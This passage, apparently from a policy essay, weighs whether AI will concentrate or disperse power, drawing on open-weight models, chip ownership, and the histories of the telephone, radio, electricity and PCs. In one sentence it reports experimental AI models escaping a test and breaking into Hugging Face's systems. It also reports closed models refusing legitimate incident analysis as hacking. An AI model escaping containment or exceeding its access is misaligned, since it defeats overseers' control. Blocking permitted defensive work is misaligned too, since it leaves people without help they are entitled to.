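In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026), a specialist in internet policy, makes a stronger claim that AI was closed from the start. Komaitis argues that the internet's design spread power. Nobody owned its basic rules for moving data, and anyone could publish or start a service without permission. The network did little more than carry data, while the computers at its edges did the processing. Large companies later built closed platforms on top of these rules, but the rules stayed open, so people could still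 leave and build something else.

Komaitis says that AI reverses each of these features. The most powerful systems depend on private data, expensive chips and a small number of experts, and the "intelligence" is at the centre. Users receive what the system produces and have little say in how it works. Since a few companies took over even an open network, Komaitis sees no hope for a technology that starts out centralized, and puts the chance that AI will help democracy on balance at "effectively zero".

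The main reply is that people can run some AI models themselves. Open-weight models let users inspect and change a system without its maker's permission, much as the early internet did. Komaitis accepts this but calls such models exceptions. The OECD treats them as more important, reporting that open-source development has reduced the cost of entry, put pressure on leading providers' prices and made users less dependent on a few companies. It also warns that a popular open system can strengthen the company behind it. Open models don't make it cheap to train a new frontier model, so the reply applies more strongly to the use of AI than to its supply.

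Some of Komaitis's evidence also has little to do with the cost or design of AI models. One example is TikTok's feed, which chooses videos for users, but a small company could run such a feed too. Komaitis recommends making it easy to move between AI systems and paying for public alternatives. These recommendations make sense only if AI's centralization depends partly on policy, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero.

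### Hayek's argument and the chain of cafés

AI could also centralize decisions in the businesses that use it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which goods are about to run out, and much of this is hard to write down or pass on. Hayek concluded that the people with this local knowledge should make the decisions.

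Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both halves of this case. It can turn local know-how into records that a head office can use, and it can process far more of them than any group of managers could. Their forecast applies to "transformative" AI, which could do all the mental work that people do.

They explain the effect with a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café and its ovens has something to fall back on if she falls out with head office, so she has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If head office owns them, she has less reason to bother, but head office can coordinate all the cafés. While only the manager can hold the local knowledge, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that she should own the café, because head office gains nothing from owning equipment it doesn't know how to use. Once AI makes the knowledge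 transferable, central ownership is certain to produce more value if:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here λ (lambda) is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when head office coordinates the cafés. N is the number of cafés, K is the number whose information head office can process, and α (alpha) is the fraction of her productivity that a manager would keep without head office. In a chain of 100 cafés whose managers would keep half their productivity, coordination must make extra effort about 15 times more productive if head office can process information from only ten cafés. If AI lets it process information from all 100, coordination needs to make extra effort only about 1.5 times more productive.

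Some companies centralized in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to give away samples. The founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. This supports the idea that better information technology can move decisions to head office, though it is only indirect evidence about AI.

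Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept several limits to their argument. AI may do badly in rare situations for which it has little data. Some decisions have to be made on the spot because instructions from the centre would arrive too late. A signal from Earth, for example, can take about 20 minutes to reach a rover on Mars. The law may require a human to decide, or people may prefer it, as when a judge passes sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking part of the economy.

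Their argument is about who makes decisions inside firms that use AI, and it would hold even if dozens of companies supplied the AI. It predicts larger firms in retailing or catering, whereas Korinek and Vipra are concerned with how many firms make the models.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can flow outwards too. Goldfarb points out that much of a franchise's hard-won knowledge, such as how to market its food and manage its supplies, is at head office, and that many of the local manager's tasks are already written down in a manual. AI could give the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company to an independent restaurant owner, who might then not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility, but they think the centre will still have the advantage where coordination is valuable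 enough.

Goldfarb adds that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why access to advanced AI should be limited, and he expects wide access if several models continue to compete. The fixed costs that Korinek and Vipra describe are a reason to doubt that several will. If only one supplier survived, the restaurant owner could end up depending on the AI company instead of the franchise.

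## The view that AI will spread capability

That restaurant owner could download an open-weight model and stop paying the AI company. Many developers, researchers and advocates expect such models to keep AI dispersed. Most accept that training a frontier model is expensive, but they argue that even if only a few firms can pay for the training, many others can still get the capability.

### One training run, many users

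The argument starts from the same costs that Korinek and Vipra use to predict concentration. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, the larger firm's average cost was $2 and the smaller firm's was $11. Suppose the smaller firm, which sells 100 million units, downloads a comparable open model instead of training its own and spends $50 million adapting it. Its average cost falls to $1.50, made up of $0.50 for adaptation and $1 for serving, so it can undercut the larger firm. Because copying a model costs little, most of the advantage of size disappears for every company except the one that paid for the training.

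Developers who train their own models can also reach a given level of capability for less than the leader paid. They can read published methods, study models that others have released, and train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. In the July 2026 open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a large group of companies defended distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. It called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

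The price of a given capability keeps falling too. In November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba replaced its three-month-old flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, with Qwen4-Max. The average cost of a task on the company's own test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Some businesses that could not justify the first price could presumably justify the second.

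### Matching the model to the job

Most tasks do not need the best model. The Microsoft letter calls on organisations to keep frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else.

Suppose a company has 100 tasks, a frontier model costs $2 per task, and a small open model that costs $0.10 per task can handle 90 of them. Using the frontier model for everything costs $200, while dividing the work costs 90 × $0.10 + 10 × $2 = $29. The frontier supplier loses nine-tenths of its revenue from this customer, but it still receives $20 of the $29, even though the small model does most of the tasks. The argument is therefore strongest if the set of valuable tasks stays fairly stable, so that cheap models gradually take it over, and weaker if each new frontier model creates valuable tasks that only it can do.

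*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing work among thousands of specialised models. Independent "judge" models would test them for qualities such as factual accuracy or legal knowledge, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable one. A small team with an excellent legal model could then find customers without building a rival to ChatGPT. The paper cites Wu's Cycle as the danger to avoid and uses Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge to defend many specialised models over one general one.

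They concede that people like a single product that does everything, which keeps specialised models from finding users. Routing could also create a new gatekeeper. If most customers reached models through one company's router, that company would decide which models got any business, much as an app store's owner does with apps.

Some advocates care more about control than cost. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. His best example is a security incident in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safety rules blocked the work as hacking.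 The staff used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead, which they could do only because no other company controlled its rules.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes the political case for spreading AI capability in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He believes that no single "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability, could serve people whose values conflict. "Rather than centralizing superintelligence, we should distribute it widely", he writes, so that people and institutions with competing interests can check one another.

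### What already works without frontier scale

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published by the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, is the broadest survey of such efforts. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study these alternatives and mapped nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, sorted by layer. Three groups wrote case studies of their own work: OpenMined, which makes software for learning from data while the data stays with its owners; the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain; and Civic AI.

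Vance-Law and Bligen conclude that concentration "need not be the endpoint of development" and that the alternatives do not have to match frontier models to be useful. They concede that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, which is a large exception, but they report working systems everywhere else. They add that most of these projects fall outside the debate about AI safety, which is mainly about a few frontier systems.

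A working system proves that something is possible, but not that many people use it or that it could survive a price war with Google. The interviewees know the field well partly because they have committed themselves to it, so they may be more hopeful than an outsider. The two exceptions affect everything else on the map, since every AI system needs chips and many small projects start from a model that a large company trained.

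### Someone still owns the chips

A person who downloads a model still needs a machine that can run it. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop. The model uses only 42 billion of them at each step, which greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the machine must still hold all of them in memory. Most users will therefore rent chips in someone else's data centre.

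Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, concludes that open weights are not enough without public computing, because the power to audit a model falls back to "whoever owns the GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Lovén argues from incentives and does not measure how much control chip owners have today.

One reply is that smaller models avoid the problem. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, which fit in 30 gigabytes at one byte each, or half that with stronger compression, so a good personal computer can run it. Another reply is that the owners of chips have to compete. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Muse Spark Open, so a customer who dislikes one company's price can run the same model at another. The owner of a closed model decides which companies may host it. A customer who rents chips from one of several hosts is much less dependent than one who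 rents a unique model from its only supplier.

Mozilla.ai, a company that promotes open AI, largely accepts that limit. In *Sovereign AI*, it advises most businesses not to compete in chips and data centres, but to own the software that runs on top. It cites Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP, the free programs on which much of the web was built. Their success suggests that open software can be good, but volunteers could write those programs on their own computers, and nobody trains a frontier model that way.

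How much the chips matter depends on the cost of entering the market. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz 2026) describes two futures in which one company's model is as good as another's. In "Generic AI", models become cheap to train and run, and resemble off-patent medicines. In "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to produce them. Interchangeable models are enough to protect customers from a single supplier, but spreading supply more widely also requires low entry costs.

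Lovén proposes combining public computing with open-weight models, for example by requiring public computing centres to offer them. A public centre that rationed access to a closed model would only add a new gatekeeper to the existing one. Even with open-weight models, whoever writes the rules for allocating computing time would have considerable power.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is buying a distributor of open models. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where more than 18 million developers share over 3 million models. In Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. If Nvidia keeps that promise, developers will notice little difference. But it could also change the terms after everyone has come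 to depend on the platform, as Wu describes other platform owners doing.

### Why companies give models away

The spread of capability through open weights depends on companies that pay to train models and then release them. Several have good commercial reasons to do so. When two products are used together, a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, so Nvidia benefits from free models that run on its chips, and cloud companies benefit from free models that customers run in their data centres. A company that has fallen behind has another reason, because a free model can force the leaders to lower their prices even if it is too weak to win many paying customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Meta, for example, has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

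Free release can also bring in money directly. Lambert (2026) explains in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that a company earning more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence to deploy Muse Spark Open. Other developers use similar terms to claim part of what large hosts earn from their models. On paper, Meta also keeps some control over the model, because its licence restricts acceptable uses and extends its conditions to the model's outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

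Governments and companies also see open models as a contest between countries. Before October 2026, by Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one. Zuckerberg has asked the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that American ones can compete, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). National rivalry can also lead to restrictions on open models. Fortune (2026) describes the July letter as part of a fight over a possible American ban on Chinese open models.

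A company with these motives can still choose not to release its next model. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a good future with AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta resumed open releases in August 2026 and published Muse Spark Open in October, but kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Mike Masnick of Techdirt agrees with Zuckerberg about decentralized AI but calls him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

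Alibaba changed course faster, after opening only one of its top "Max" models. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first Max model whose weights anyone could download, as PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, noted. Three months later, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed and promised to open only smaller models from the same family.

Advocates can reply that nobody can recall weights already released, so if a company stops releasing new ones, its users still have an ageing model. Other companies may also fill the gap. In the October week when Meta released Muse Spark Open, Reflection and the French company Mistral announced strong models, though neither had yet released the weights. This reply is convincing while several well-funded companies are trying to catch up. But a company has less reason to release its weights as it nears the front and can charge for its best work,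 so open models may keep appearing but remain slightly behind the leading ones. If only two or three developers survived, there might be nobody with both the money to train a strong model and a reason to give it away.

### Access and bargaining power

People can have a powerful tool and still be in no better position to bargain. Zuckerberg answers this worry by imagining a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone did, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

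The example depends on both sides having equally good lawyers, which Meta's plans make unlikely. Meta would give everyone a free version and auction extra computing, so a landlord could pay for a much longer search for arguments than a tenant could. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg expects the police and other defenders to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing and can get more intelligence out of the same models. The same advantage would help a rich litigant against a poor one.

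Equal tools may not help either if someone else controls a step the user cannot skip. Lovén points out that only a licensed doctor can prescribe, even when a model has done much of the diagnosis. A patient with an excellent medical model is better informed but still needs the doctor to get the medicine. Businesses can be in a similar position. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) argues that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value goes to the American laboratories and cloud companies that both supply and compete with them.

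For a business, the best answer is that open models provide an alternative to its current supplier. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a closed model and could run an open one for $600,000, after spending $100,000 on the switch. If its supplier charges more than $700,000, the company saves money in the first year by leaving. It can use the threat of leaving to get a lower price without actually switching. Kostanyan cites an estimate that three providers account for about 88 percent of American businesses' use of language models through paid interfaces. That share could stay just as high while open models pushed prices down. The patient gains much less from this competition, because a cheaper model still cannot prescribe medication.

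## What happened to the telephone, radio and electricity

People once had hopes for the telephone, the radio and the electric motor much like those they now have for open-weight models. We know how these older technologies turned out, and the records are good enough to show when supply was open, when it closed and what changed in between. The records used here are nearly all American, so they are weak evidence about what might have happened under other countries' laws.

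### The telephone

The telephone industry began closed. Alexander Graham Bell's company, later AT&T and usually called Bell, went into business in 1877. Its only large competitor, Western Union, agreed to withdraw in 1879 to settle a patent suit. *Universal Service* (Mueller 1997) describes how Bell used its patents until 1894. Bell shut down a company in Utica, New York, that had 300 subscribers, and its agents confiscated the telephones of an Indiana farmer who had run a private line to a tenant's house. It charged its local licensees $14 a year for each telephone, which cost about $4 to make. By 1894 there was one Bell telephone for every 225 Americans, and at least 85 percent of them were in businesses.

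Bell's two basic patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894, according to the libertarian publication Mises Wire. Of the independent commercial telephone companies that opened from 1894 to 1898, 1,074 lasted until 1902. Many did well by connecting places that Bell had ignored. In Quincy, Illinois, Bell's customers could call Springfield and Peoria, each more than 100 miles away, but no other town in their own county. By 1904, 60 percent of places with at least 5,000 people had competing exchanges (the switching centres that connect calls), up from 2 percent ten years earlier.

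*Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai 2013) gives a widely used measure of Bell's decline, putting its market share at 95 percent in 1894 and 49 percent in 1907. The 1907 figure makes Bell look weaker than it was, because some independents had by then connected their lines to Bell's. Mueller's figures imply that Bell and these partners together had about 63 percent of American telephones that year.

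Where Bell and an independent competed, a customer of one could not call a customer of the other, so many businesses paid for two telephones. Neither side wanted to connect. A Bell representative in Missouri explained that his exchange reached 6,000 people and his competitor's reached 1,000, so a law forcing them to connect would let the competitor offer access to 7,000 people without spending anything. The independents had similar fears about the small-town lines they controlled. In 1896 a telephone company in Norwalk, Ohio, brought a lawsuit that could have established a right to connect, but other Ohio independents persuaded it to drop the case. Since neither side could use the other's lines, each had to build more of its own, and both spread into the countryside.

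After Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907, Bell offered independents much easier terms for connecting to its system in places where it had no exchange, but it still refused to connect most of its direct competitors. The share of telephones in those places that were connected to Bell's system rose from 25 percent at the start of 1907 to 81 percent three years later. This left the independents that competed with Bell without the partners they needed for a rival network. Bell also cut its long-distance rates in parts of Ohio, where its traffic rose by 53 percent and its revenue fell by only 12 percent. The owners of its main long-distance rival there soon sold out, and so did many local companies. In places with at least 5,000 people, the share of Bell's exchanges that faced a competitor fell from 59 percent at the start of 1907 to 37 percent in October 1913.

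The purchases led to an antitrust suit. In December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised the government that the company would give up control of Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and open its long-distance lines to independents. Many independents celebrated the Kingsbury Commitment, but it did little for competition. AT&T offered to connect only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, although 95 percent of calls went shorter distances, and it added a 10-cent fee to each call.

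The ban on purchases soon weakened too, because the Justice Department let Bell buy a competitor if it gave up as many telephones somewhere else. Suppose Bell and an independent each had half the telephones in two cities of equal size, giving each city a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 5,000. If they traded customers so that each had one city to itself, Bell's total share would not change, but the index in both cities would rise to 10,000. Congress removed the remaining obstacle in 1921 with the Willis-Graham Act, which let competing telephone companies merge if a federal regulator agreed. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* reports that 271 of 274 requests to buy companies succeeded.

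Historians disagree about why competition ended. Gabel (1994), in *Competition in a Network Industry*, blames AT&T's predatory behaviour, which worked because regulation and poor access to capital kept challengers from entering all markets at once. The rate cuts in Ohio fit that explanation. But Gabel's study ends in 1910, and Bell still had local competitors in 1,234 places at the end of 1913.

Mueller gives more weight to customers, who wanted to call everyone. The best evidence comes from one independent company in western New York. In Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers, the independent was losing customers even though it had installed automatic switching and advertised its lower rates. In nearby Jamestown, the same company was larger than Bell and its share was growing. We would expect this pattern from a network effect, and it would be hard to explain if Bell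 simply offered better service. Voters also came to favour consolidation. In 1917, 63 percent of Kentucky voters approved an amendment that exempted telephone companies from the state's ban on mergers between competing carriers.

Economies of scale did not cause the telephone industry to reconcentrate, at least in local service. Bell's managers found that the cost per customer rose as an exchange grew, and one manager thought rates would have to go up by $5 for every 100 new subscribers. Growing from 100 subscribers to 200 raises the number of pairs an exchange might have to connect from 4,950 to 19,900, which helps explain why switching became so expensive.

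Competing exchanges could have connected with each other, giving customers one network with several owners. Most states passed laws letting regulators require connections, but some courts treated this as taking a company's property, and a report in Los Angeles found that connecting two large systems fully would be prohibitively expensive. Bell also saw an advantage in waiting. One of its executives expected to run two systems in Louisville "until the people there get tired of two systems" and were willing to accept a merger with higher rates. In small towns, where starting a telephone company was still cheap, regulators kept new ones out. Ohio's commission turned away a company that offered one village lower rates, even though the village government supported it. A network effect made a single system popular, but Bell's bargaining and the regulators' decisions did much to determine who would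 own it.

Telephone use kept spreading as competition declined. By 1920 there were 13 telephones for every 100 Americans, about 30 times the rate in 1894, and practically every community had an exchange or a line.

The government sued AT&T in the 1970s and reopened the industry by breaking the company up in 1984. AT&T had argued that a 1956 settlement already approved its structure, according to History of Computer Communications. Competition for local customers came only later, with new technology. By 2013, Pai said, more than a third of American households had mobile phones but no landline.

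### Radio

Early radio stations had many kinds of owners. The United States had 98 stations in March 1922 and more than 500 six months later, according to the history site earlyradiohistory.us. By January 1923 the licence holders included 72 universities, colleges and schools, 69 newspapers, 29 department stores and 12 religious organisations. In *Tower in Babel*, Barnouw attributes the rush to a widespread feeling that broadcasting was a key to influence and power.

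The equipment business was much less open. In 1920 and 1921, a few companies agreed to pool their patents and divide up the market. General Electric and Westinghouse got the exclusive right to make receivers, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) the right to sell them, and AT&T the right to make and sell transmitters, according to the FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). RCA later licensed other manufacturers, which opened up the supply of radio sets as broadcasting was starting to close.

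Some early owners gave up before the government did much to regulate them. About two years after the boom of 1922, the magazine Radio Broadcast counted only 42 newspaper stations. It suggested that newspapers had gone into radio because they were worried about it and had then found little to fear. Over the same period, the number of religious stations tripled to 31, and the number of educational stations grew by half. Cost was a wider problem, because most stations had no income of their own and depended on subsidies from their owners. Weeks notes that these subsidies became too expensive for most owners, partly because stations had to replace equipment so often.

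Interference was a problem too. According to earlyradiohistory.us' *United States Pioneer Broadcast Service Stations*, the government's first broadcasting rules, in December 1921, provided only two wavelengths, so nearby stations had to take turns or drown each other out. The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission, which reassigned frequencies and broadcasting hours. The FCC's figures imply that the number of licensed stations fell from about 700 at the end of 1927 to about 580 in 1933.

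The changes hurt college stations. *Radio Channels for College Stations* (Education by Radio, 1931) includes complaints from one station that had to share its time with three others and from another that people five miles away could hardly receive after 7 p.m. Education by Radio reported that the commission had licensed 95 educational institutions since 1927, but only 44 of their stations were operating at the start of 1932. By the commission's measure, commercial stations held about 94 percent of broadcasting capacity.

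Interference made it necessary to limit the number of stations, but the commission chose to give colleges such poor frequencies. That choice was not the only reason for the decline, since 23 of the institutions had asked to transfer their licences. A poor frequency may have made a station less worth paying for, so the effects of regulation and cost are hard to separate.

National networks grew as colleges were leaving. A network sends the same programmes to many stations over telephone wires and sells advertising on all of them. This creates economies of scale, because an expensive programme costs little more to make for a hundred stations than for one. RCA's network, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), had 19 stations when it began in 1926 and 214 at the end of 1940. Its main competitor, the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), started in 1927.

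By 1938 these two companies' networks included 40 percent of commercial stations but more than 85 percent of night-time transmitting power, according to the FCC. The two companies took more than half of the industry's revenue from selling airtime, through their networks and the stations they ran. The FCC also found that broadcasting did not require much capital. NBC earned 80 percent of the value of its broadcasting property in a single year, a return that would normally attract competitors.

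Exclusive contracts helped keep competitors out. CBS had prohibited its stations from joining other networks since 1927. NBC had no such clause for ten years but added one in 1936, two years after a third national network, Mutual, was founded. By then, both companies' standard contracts bound stations for five years and the network for only one. In 1939 Mutual had the exclusive right to broadcast baseball's World Series. NBC and CBS told their stations to honor their contracts, and thousands of potential listeners missed the games.

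NBC argued that its contracts were reasonable because a shortage of frequencies had already made free competition impossible. The FCC concluded that the shortage made the contracts unreasonable. Fewer than 50 of the 92 American cities with more than 100,000 people had three or more full-time stations, so if NBC and CBS each tied up one station per city, a new network would find a full-time station in few of them. The timing of NBC's exclusivity clause supports the FCC, because frequencies were already limited but NBC added the clause only when a new competitor appeared.

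The FCC issued new rules in 1941 to limit these contracts and to stop one company from running two national networks. RCA did not sell the network that became ABC until it had lost in the Supreme Court, as Macmillan's *The Radio Act of 1927* recounts. The sale raised the number of network owners from three to four, but there were still four networks. Giving stations more freedom to choose their programmes probably did more to open the industry than the sale did.

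Radio only partly fits the sequence of opening and reconcentration. National networks had no open phase, because only two companies ran them until 1934. Stations did have one, but their ownership never became nearly as concentrated as that of the networks. In 1929 *United States Radio* still listed 65 college stations, 46 belonging to churches and similar institutions, and 82 belonging to newspapers. In 1941 NBC and CBS together held the licences of only 18 stations. Control over programmes reconcentrated most clearly, as two companies took over many of the choices that hundreds of station owners had once made.

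### Electricity

Electricity seemed likely to help small producers. A steam engine was too big and expensive for many workshops, but a workshop could buy a small motor and pay only for the power it used. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote that electric power had given small industries "a new impulse". He had seen this in villages that generated electricity from water power, and in cities where the machines that lit the lamps at night drove motors during the day. The American critic Lewis Mumford, quoted by the anarchist think tank C4SS, later praised Kropotkin for recognising how flexible electric power was.

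Electric motors spread power both between factories and within them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change in manufacturing from 1880 to 1930. At first, one steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts that ran through the factory, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. By the end of the period, electric motors drove individual machines. Factories needed less energy to run their machinery and, more importantly, produced more with the same labour and capital. Machines no longer had to stand beside a shaft, so owners could arrange the work in a better order. They had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit, and the economist Paul David later used this history to explain why a new technology can take decades to raise productivity.

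Kropotkin was right that electricity would make power available in small amounts. But large factories could buy motors too, so motors did not necessarily favour small firms.

Electricity production went in the opposite direction. In the early years, many factories and large buildings generated their own electricity, and private companies competed to supply city centres. According to the US census, utilities produced about two-fifths of American electricity in 1902 and about four-fifths in 1930. Most of the rest came from factories' own plants. City-owned utilities never produced more than about 8 percent.

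Central power stations won partly because of load factor, which measures how steadily customers use the plant:

load factor = average power used ÷ highest power used

Suppose a power station serves only lamps, which use 1,000 kilowatts from 6 p.m. to midnight and nothing at other times. The station produces 6,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 250 kilowatts, so its load factor is 25 percent. If interest and other fixed costs are $240 a day, they come to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

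A factory needs 500 kilowatts from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., or 6,000 kilowatt-hours a day, the same amount the lamps use. It could build its own plant, half the size of the station, with fixed costs of $120 a day, or 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the station is idle during those hours, so it can supply the factory without buying more equipment, which raises the station's load factor to 50 percent. If the station charges the factory 1 cent per kilowatt-hour towards fixed costs, it collects $60 a day, and the lamp users cover the remaining $180, or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both the factory and the lamp users pay less than they would if supplied separately, so the factory has no reason to build a plant.

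Power companies understood this well. *The Development Of The Central Station*, one of the period's explanations of pricing, written from a power company's point of view, argued that a better load factor would probably let companies charge less per unit and still make more money. Some companies already offered a lower rate at certain hours to encourage customers to use power then. Using lighting machinery to drive motors during the day, the practice that impressed Kropotkin, also raised the load factor. It gave workshops cheap power and gave central stations an advantage over anyone who generated power alone.

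Load factor can explain why one company supplied a whole city or several connected towns, but not why the same investors owned utilities in places with no power lines between them. They did so through holding companies, which bought controlling stakes in many local utilities. The most famous investor was Samuel Insull, who had large interests in companies including Commonwealth Edison and Northern Indiana Public Service, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Martin Insull's 1931 PUF article*. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity industry.

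In 1931 Insull's brother Martin debated in the same magazine whether the government should regulate holding companies. A 1935 law began that regulation and broke up many of the large groups, but most local utilities remained monopolies. Generation started to reopen to competition only after a 1978 law required utilities to buy power from some independent producers.

### Which layers closed

All three technologies spread to many more users after supply had concentrated. Concentration sometimes helped them spread, as when central stations sold cheap power during the day. The number of people with telephones or electric motors was therefore a poor guide to how many companies would supply the service.

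In each industry, control became concentrated in the layer that connected everyone else. Telephone companies ran the exchanges and long-distance lines, broadcasting networks sent programmes to stations, and utilities ran the power stations and wires. Radio stations and electric motors, at the ends of these systems, continued to have many more owners. The telephone is a partial exception, because Bell also controlled the telephones in its customers' homes.

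Electricity fits the claimed sequence best of the three, since generation itself was first open and then closed, largely because of cost. As the table shows, the telephone fits only if we start in 1894 and leave out the earlier patent monopoly.

| | Telephone | Radio | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Closed by Bell's patents until 1894 | Stations open, equipment closed by pooled patents | Open, with many private plants and local companies |
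| Open phase | 1894 to about 1913 | About 1922 to 1927 | 1880s to about 1910 |
| Closing cause | Network effect, Bell's contracts and purchases, and regulators who kept out new companies | Cost of running stations, reassigned frequencies and exclusive contracts | Load factor and other economies of scale, then holding companies |
| Layer that closed | Local exchanges and long-distance lines | National supply of programmes | Generation and distribution |
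| Layer that stayed open | None fully, though independents kept many small towns | Station ownership | Motors and the machines they drove |

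## What happened to personal computers and the web

The computer industry began closed, as the telephone industry had. In the 1960s the standard machine was the mainframe, a large computer that served a whole company or government agency. IBM's cheapest model cost more than $100,000, as Wu (2023) recounts in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, and the US government estimated that IBM took about 70 percent of the industry's revenue. Reason's *IBM* (1974) put the company's earlier peak at 90 percent. IBM sold hardware, programs and accessories as one package. Computers from different makers could not work together, so IBM's customers usually bought everything from IBM.

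### The personal computer

Hobbyists began the open phase. The MITS Altair, a $395 kit released in 1975, sold a few thousand units that year. In *Total Share*, Reimer (2012) found more than 100 manufacturers of incompatible computers in a single 1980 magazine. None of them dominated the market as IBM dominated mainframes. Even the popular Apple II peaked at nearly one-sixth of the market, according to Low End Mac's calculation from Reimer's figures. Both supply and use had decentralized, since many firms made computers and individuals could afford them.

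IBM joined this market in August 1981 with a machine built largely from other companies' parts, including an Intel processor and Microsoft's operating system, MS-DOS. Other manufacturers could buy the same parts and make computers that ran the same programs. These IBM-compatible machines came to make up more than half of the market in 1986, according to OSNews' *30 Years of Personal Computer Market Share Figures*. By 2000 they accounted for 97 percent of units sold, according to the blog Penmachine (2003).

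IBM's design became the standard for personal computers (PCs), but IBM did not come to dominate PC sales. Wikipedia's *Market share of personal computer vendors* gives it 16.3 percent of PC revenue in 1991 and 13.6 percent in 1993, when the five largest makers together had only 44 percent. Those shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index below 700. Microsoft had more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, which puts the index for that market above 8,100. PC makers have since consolidated, and three of them sold about 64 percent of all PCs in 2025, but PC manufacturing never became as concentrated as operating systems did.

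### Why control moved to the owners of components

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) studied thirty years of the computer industry and concluded that competition between families of compatible machines and programs mattered more than competition between firms. Customers had paid for programs and training that worked with one family, so they rarely switched to another for a better machine. New families started with customers the mainframe makers did not serve, and only later competed for the mainframe's work. PCs sold first to hobbyists and then to office workers, and by the 1990s networks of PCs and servers were doing jobs that companies had once given to mainframes.

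The PC also differed from the mainframe in who could change its design. IBM had designed every important part of its mainframes, but different firms led in the PC's processors, operating systems and finished machines. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this divided technical leadership. It meant that IBM could no longer set the direction alone. In 1986 Compaq, which made compatible machines, sold a PC with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did. When IBM introduced its own new design, the PS/2, a year later, most other makers ignored it.

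IBM had the money and skill to lead in PCs but failed to do so. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) explain this failure in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* by arguing that an old business and a new one can obstruct each other inside the same firm. For example, a mainframe business protects a reputation for careful, long-supported products, while a PC business has to release cheap machines quickly. If the two share a brand and sales staff, one has to compromise.

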